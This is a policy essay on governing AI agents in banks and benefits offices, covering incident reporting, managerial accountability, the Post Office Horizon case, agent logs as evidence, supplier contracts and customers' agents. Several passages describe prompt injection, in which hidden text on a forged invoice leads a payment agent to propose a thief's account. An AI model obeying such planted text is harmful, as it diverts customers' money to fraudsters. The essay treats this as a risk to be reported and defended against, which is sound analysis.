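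Australia already has a version of the second protection. When a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate about a cyber incident, "limited use" laws from 2024 generally prevent regulators from using that information as evidence against the company. The rapid review recommended exploring something similar for AI incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee recommended extending the protection to information that companies are compelled to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they found. This resembles the aviation arrangement and seems a fair exchange, provided the protection excludes deliberate wrongdoing.

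Under current UK plans, reports are less likely to go to a body separate from the regulator. The FCA, which fines banks, wants to receive near-miss reports itself, so firms will probably report what they think it would discover anyway and describe the rest cautiously. The AI Security Institute might be a better recipient because it has technical staff and no power to punish, but it would have to learn about payments and casework. An industry body could also collect the reports, though small banks might worry about revealing their mistakes to larger competitors.

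People have a right to know about errors public agencies make in their cases. If an agent wrongly stops a family's benefit, the agency can't keep the mistake in a confidential database while the family waits for money. A confidential scheme would suit near misses that harmed nobody, but agencies would still have to correct real errors and tell the people affected. The scheme could also let caseworkers report problems outside their own department. Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt went to the senior officials responsible for it, who didn't act on them.

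### What a useful report contains

Short forms get more reports. The FCA cut its form to ten required questions for about 90% of the firms it regulates. For an agent failure, a bank should add enough detail for another institution to check whether the same thing could happen there. This example covers a payment that the fictional bank's clerk stopped:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| When the failure began and when someone noticed | 10:14; 10:31, when the clerk phoned the supplier |
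| What the agent was allowed to do | Prepare a change of account for approval |
| What it did | Skipped the name check and proposed a thief's account |
| Model, instructions, tools and permissions | Exact versions; the supplier had updated the model two days earlier |
| What set it off | A line in pale grey type on a forged invoice |
| Which safeguards failed and which worked | A text filter missed the line; the phone call exposed the forgery |
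| Harm done and harm avoided | None; $20,000 |
| Similar cases | Two in the past month, one of which the bank had paid |
| Who else may be at risk | Banks whose agents read invoices with the same model |
| What nobody knows yet | Whether the update made the model easier to fool |

The search for similar cases is the most valuable part. In this example, it starts from a near miss and finds an actual loss of $20,000 that the bank hadn't noticed. The report should present the agent's own explanation only as a lead to investigate.

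The first report can be incomplete. Under the UK rules, firms start by reporting what they can reasonably be expected to know at that stage. The larger firms and payment firms then report important changes and complete the report within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional cases. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was useful as a first report because it described how the agent got in and what it read, and offered supporting evidence. But it was late and went to a poorly watched inbox.

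### Cost, volume, attackers and lawsuits

Firms complained to the FCA that reporting takes staff away from fixing the problem. The complaint is partly fair when a payment firm has only four hours to report, though a short form with a few known facts shouldn't take long. Reporting near misses would cost one bank little. If errors are as common among the 220 repairs that clerks review each day as among the other repairs, clerks will catch about two errors a day, or 460 in a working year. At half an hour each, reporting all of them would take 230 hours and cost $11,500.

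The larger problem is the number of reports the recipient would have to read. If 500 banks did the same, they would send 230,000 a year, more than twice as many as NASA gets for aviation. Nobody would read most of them carefully, and a warning about a faulty update could be missed among thousands of reports of routine forgeries. Banks also feared over-reporting under the UK rules, and about 43% of those who answered the FCA's question on its draft thresholds disagreed with the thresholds. It would be better for banks to file a full report when the cause is new or only the last safeguard worked, and to send monthly counts of everything else.

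Firms also worried that detailed reports could help attackers. The FCA promised encryption and limits on who can see the data, but a collection of every bank's weak points would still be an attractive target. The recipient could store the planted text apart from the description and publish nothing until suppliers have fixed the fault. Keeping quiet is also risky, because a thief who finds an invoice that fools one agent can try it on every bank that uses the same model.

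Legal risk is the hardest objection to answer. A frank account of a failure could help a regulator or a customer's lawyer show that the bank knew its agent was unsafe. Limited-use protection restricts how the regulator can use a report, but not necessarily how a customer can, and a law that kept every report out of court would make it harder for people to recover their losses. One compromise would be to protect reports of near misses, where nobody has lost money, and let courts use reports of actual harm. Banks would then have a reason to tell others about a weakness before anyone loses money.

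## Holding institutions and their suppliers responsible

When an agent makes a mistake, a customer or regulator needs somebody other than the agent to hold responsible. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The FCA's Mills Review takes this point from the Law Commission, which advises on the law of England and Wales.

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812 over wrong information from the chatbot on its website. In 2022 the chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own answers, and rejected it.

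A bank would find it just as hard to avoid responsibility. Suppose the repair agent sends the builder's $20,000 to a thief. A UK bank would normally have to refund the builder, because he told it to pay one account and it paid another. But the refund wouldn't settle whether a manager should have prevented the error, or whether the company that supplied the agent should share the cost.

### What the FCA expects of firms and their managers

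The FCA issued guidance on agents on 24 November 2026. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an agent or buys one, The Paypers reports. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage them, including under stress. Penalties for breaking existing rules can include fines, public censure, prosecution, and bans on individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

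Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a firm gives a named person responsibility for each important area, and the regulator approves the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer under this regime.

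The agent at the fictional bank could misdirect $1 million in 15 minutes despite the bank's safeguards. If the head of payment operations could show the test results, the hourly cap and the record of a shutdown drill, she would probably have a good defence, because she would be judged on what she did beforehand. The bank would still have to refund its customers. Her position would be much weaker if she had relied instead on the supplier's assurance that the agent was accurate.

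The Mills Review expects the regime to work well while AI assists or recommends. It becomes harder to apply when people only approve an agent's actions, and hardest when they merely watch, because a manager may struggle to show that she had any real control. No firm that responded wanted to change who is accountable, but firms wanted clearer guidance on which steps count as reasonable.

*AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that staff at the firms that added governance only after deployment had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (Mondaq, 2026) says the regulator will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable. The fictional bank could put both names in the agent's inventory entry.

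### Ministers, officials, courts and auditors

A benefits office has no senior managers regime. Responsibility for its agent is divided among people who each hold part of it:

- **Ministers** answer to parliament, but the penalty is political, and they have often changed jobs by the time a failure comes to light.
- **Officials** answer to their employer. In the UK, each department's most senior official also answers personally to Parliament for how it spends public money.
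- **Courts** can overturn an unlawful decision, though usually only after someone has the money and persistence to bring a case.
- **Auditors** can expose a failure and recommend changes, but generally can't order an agency to stop.

These routes are slow. In July 2022, nearly nine years after Michigan's unemployment agency began using its system, the state's highest court ruled that people falsely accused through the system could sue the state for damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

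Penalties also tend to miss the people who made the decisions. In September 2024, an official inquiry found that 12 current and former Australian public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times over Robodebt, but it couldn't penalise those who had left. In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using people's nationality. Taxpayers bore the cost because one public body was paying another.

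Without a new law, an agency could adopt the most useful part of the banking regime by publicly naming one official for each AI agent that affects people's money and giving that official the power to stop the agent. Robodebt had critics inside government, but none of them had the power to stop it.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In 1999, the UK's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded that they cover it. It also prosecuted many of them itself, using Horizon's records as evidence.

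A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them had escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon had bugs and Post Office officials should have known, yet managers at both maintained what the inquiry called a fiction that the data was accurate. Williams saw "a real possibility" that Horizon was connected to 13 suicides, The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports.

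The law of evidence made Horizon's records hard to challenge. Law Gazette explains that in 2000 Parliament repealed a rule requiring prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Courts then presumed that it was, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to displace this presumption. But subpostmasters couldn't inspect Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Even the Post Office could make only a limited number of free requests a year for Fujitsu's detailed transaction data.

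More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls in their branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

The public has paid most of the cost. Post Office victims had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, and Fujitsu had contributed nothing despite admitting a "moral obligation", according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Police have identified 53 people of interest and interviewed 13 under caution. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that a shortage of investigators could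 delay this by up to five years.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report focused on the harm to victims and on compensation. It left the question of individual blame for later, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry plans to publish all the remaining volumes together.

### An agent's log as evidence

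An agent's log deserves at least as much suspicion as the records of Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software. A language model may have written part of the log, and even ordinary code may record the agent's tool calls incompletely or incorrectly.

A high accuracy rate doesn't make the log good evidence against one person. Suppose a benefits agent interviews 100,000 claimants a year by text message, and in one interview in 1,000 it wrongly records that the claimant admitted to undeclared work. That creates 100 false admissions. If another 50 claimants really did admit it, the records point to 150 people, most of them innocent:

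100 ÷ (100 + 50) = 67%

A prosecutor could truthfully tell a court that the agent's records were 99.9% accurate even though two out of three defendants were innocent.

The office should therefore never penalise someone on the log alone. It needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the claimant's original messages or an employer's payroll record. It should also give the accused person the raw records, a list of the system's known faults, and the names of everyone who could have altered the log. A copy of the log that neither the agent nor its supplier can change would settle some disputes. Staff need the same protection. If the bank's log records that a clerk approved a thief's account, the clerk is entitled to ask what was on her screen at the time.

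In January 2025, the UK government began to reconsider the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated records. An institution can adopt a stricter rule for itself by accepting the burden of proving that its agent worked correctly.

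### What a contract must secure

A bank can't explain its agent to a regulator or a court if the supplier controls the evidence. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to review their contracts for outside AI applications. In the EU, DORA already requires contracts for critical technology services to cover help with incidents, rights of inspection and audit, and an exit with enough time to move. For the repair agent, the terms might be:

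| Term | What the bank should ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 90 days, with the old version still running | Repeating the trials beside staff and in limited release takes about eight weeks |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours, sent to a desk that somebody staffs all night | The bank may have its own deadlines, and other customers may see a fault first |
| Audit rights | Logs, test results and known faults, open to the bank, its regulator and an independent auditor | The bank has to show that it understands the agent |
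| Limits on data use | No training on customers' messages; deletion at the end; a list of every company that handles the data | Invoices and messages contain other people's private details |
| Tested exit | A yearly exercise in which the bank works through the queue without this supplier | A plan that nobody has tried may depend on staff or software the bank no longer has |

The other rights are weaker without a tested exit, because a supplier has little reason to respect a customer that can't leave. If testing a replacement took the bank 60 working days and it had only five clerks to do the repairs in the meantime, the backlog would reach 90,000 payments, worth $1.8 billion. The bank therefore needs either a second agent that has already passed the tests or a way to bring back the other 15 clerks.

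A bank's contract with its supplier is unlikely to cover a large loss. Standard software terms often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $500,000 a year and the agent misdirects $20 million, a successful claim would recover 2.5% of the money. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends considering cyber insurance because of the growing risk of attacks, but a policy written for attacks may not cover losses from an agent choosing the wrong account.

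Small banks and local agencies may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. They could negotiate as a group, or keep the agent at a lower autonomy level if the supplier refuses. If a supplier won't give notice of model changes, the bank can't retest the agent after each change, so it shouldn't let the agent release payments on its own.

### Dependence on a supplier's supplier

The fictional bank might buy its repair agent from one company, an AI monitor from another and a backup agent from a third. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If the outages are unrelated, all three will be down together one-millionth of the time:

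0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But all three companies may rent the same language model from the same developer. If failures of that model cause nearly all the outages, the three products will be down together almost 1% of the time, about 10,000 times as often as if they failed independently. Perhaps none of the bank's three contracts mentions the developer.

FCA guidance from October encourages firms to look for this. Mondaq advises them to map the AI they use indirectly through service providers. Firms should also understand how far they rely on a single model and keep fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The bank's contracts could require each supplier to name its model and cloud provider, and to warn the bank before changing either.

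A developer can also withdraw a model deliberately. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. Windsurf could switch to other providers, but a bank that switched in five days would be using an agent it hadn't properly tested.

When many institutions rely on one supplier, their backup plans can fail together too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If a widely used language model failed, hundreds of banks might try to hire the same temporary clerks or switch to the same rival model at once, and the rival might not have the capacity to serve them all.

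No bank can solve that problem alone. The Mills Review finds that AI strains operational resilience before it strains personal accountability, even where people use it only as a tool, because so many firms depend on the same few providers. It recommends a joint plan for AI failures that affect several firms, with agreed roles and rehearsals. The UK Treasury can also place a supplier under direct oversight as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. The EU has a similar power, and its first list, published in November 2025, named 19 technology companies, including Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

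### Customers' own agents

The bank must also deal with agents that it neither developed nor bought. For example, a builder might have his own agent that pays his suppliers. Such agents are already common in China, where Alipay handled 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026, according to the FCA's review. In the UK, about one in five adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions.

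When a customer's agent sends an instruction, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, what the customer allowed it to do, and whether that permission is still valid, but at present it often can't find out. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents and no standard way to verify an agent, so a bank can't easily distinguish a customer's agent from an impostor. The open banking system, through which customers let other companies use their accounts, is designed for a person to click "approve", but an agent may act weeks after its owner last gave it instructions.

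The solution is a mandate that the bank can check automatically. The builder might let his agent pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a week in total until the end of March. The bank would check every payment against those limits. The builder should also be able to cancel the mandate at the bank, in case the problem lies with the agent or the company behind it.

A mandate settles some arguments about losses, but not all. The table gives the probable result under UK payment law:

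| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a listed supplier twice, within its limits | The builder, if the supplier won't repay and the agent's developer isn't liable |
| The agent pays an account outside the mandate, and the bank lets it through | The bank |
| A thief steals the agent's key and sends a payment | The bank, unless the builder was grossly negligent |
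| Planted text tricks the agent into paying a thief, within its limits | Unclear |

The last case is difficult because the builder did authorise the agent. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 when fraudsters deceive them into sending money. The rule covers deception of a person, and it isn't clear whether it also covers deception of that person's software. US law has a similar gap. If a consumer gives someone else the means to use her account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer have permission. She could therefore lose the bank's protection by giving an agent her password.

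The Paypers reports that the FCA's November guidance asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. The Mills Review predicts that a bank unsure of its liability will ask the customer to confirm every step. That protects the bank but removes most of the benefit of having an agent. The review recommends setting common standards through the FCA's existing work on open finance, which would extend data sharing beyond bank accounts. It acknowledges that agents may spread before those standards are ready.

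### Whether existing law is enough

The FCA considers existing law sufficient for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator wanted to make full use of its current powers and was not asking for new ones, The Legal 500 reports. The best argument for this view is that a bank's duty to its customers doesn't depend on the technology it uses. A bank that pays the wrong account has failed whether a clerk, a fixed rule or an agent chose the account. A detailed rule for agents would also date quickly, since developers released more than 20 leading models while the Mills Review was under way. A bank might also follow the rule's wording without making its agent safe.

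Critics reply that the law holds the bank responsible for a model that only the developer can inspect or change, and that the developer may have no duty to the bank's customers. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do.

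Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper by four UK regulators and adds that one agent can come under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. A customer with a complaint may then struggle to find a regulator that will take charge of it. MPs on the Treasury Committee had already criticised the authorities in January for a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The MPs asked the FCA for practical guidance on consumer protection and accountability by the end of the year.

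The Mills Review sides mostly with the FCA but concedes part of the critics' case. It calls the overall framework sound, and makes seven recommendations:

1. Review how general-purpose chatbots influence financial decisions without being regulated, and later seek stronger powers over such services.
2. Coordinate better with other regulators, in the UK and abroad.
3. Track how autonomous firms' AI becomes, and clarify what the rules require of managers.
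4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models itself.
5. Set standards for customers' agents, covering identity, consent and liability.
6. Use AI agents in supervision.
7. Develop a free public service that helps people with their finances.

The FCA is working on six of the seven. The Paypers reports that the FCA won't build the public service and will extend existing projects instead. The service was meant to narrow a real gap, since only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice.

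The FCA has the stronger case on a bank's own agent, because existing law already gives the builder a claim against his bank and gives the regulator a manager to question. The critics are right about suppliers and customers' agents. A bank's duties don't give it access to information that only the developer has, or evidence of what a customer authorised. Narrow rules could require developers to warn regulated customers before changing or withdrawing a model, and could settle who pays when someone uses planted text to deceive a customer's agent. Neither rule would do much for a benefits claimant, who can't switch to another benefits office and may wait years for a court to rule on her case.
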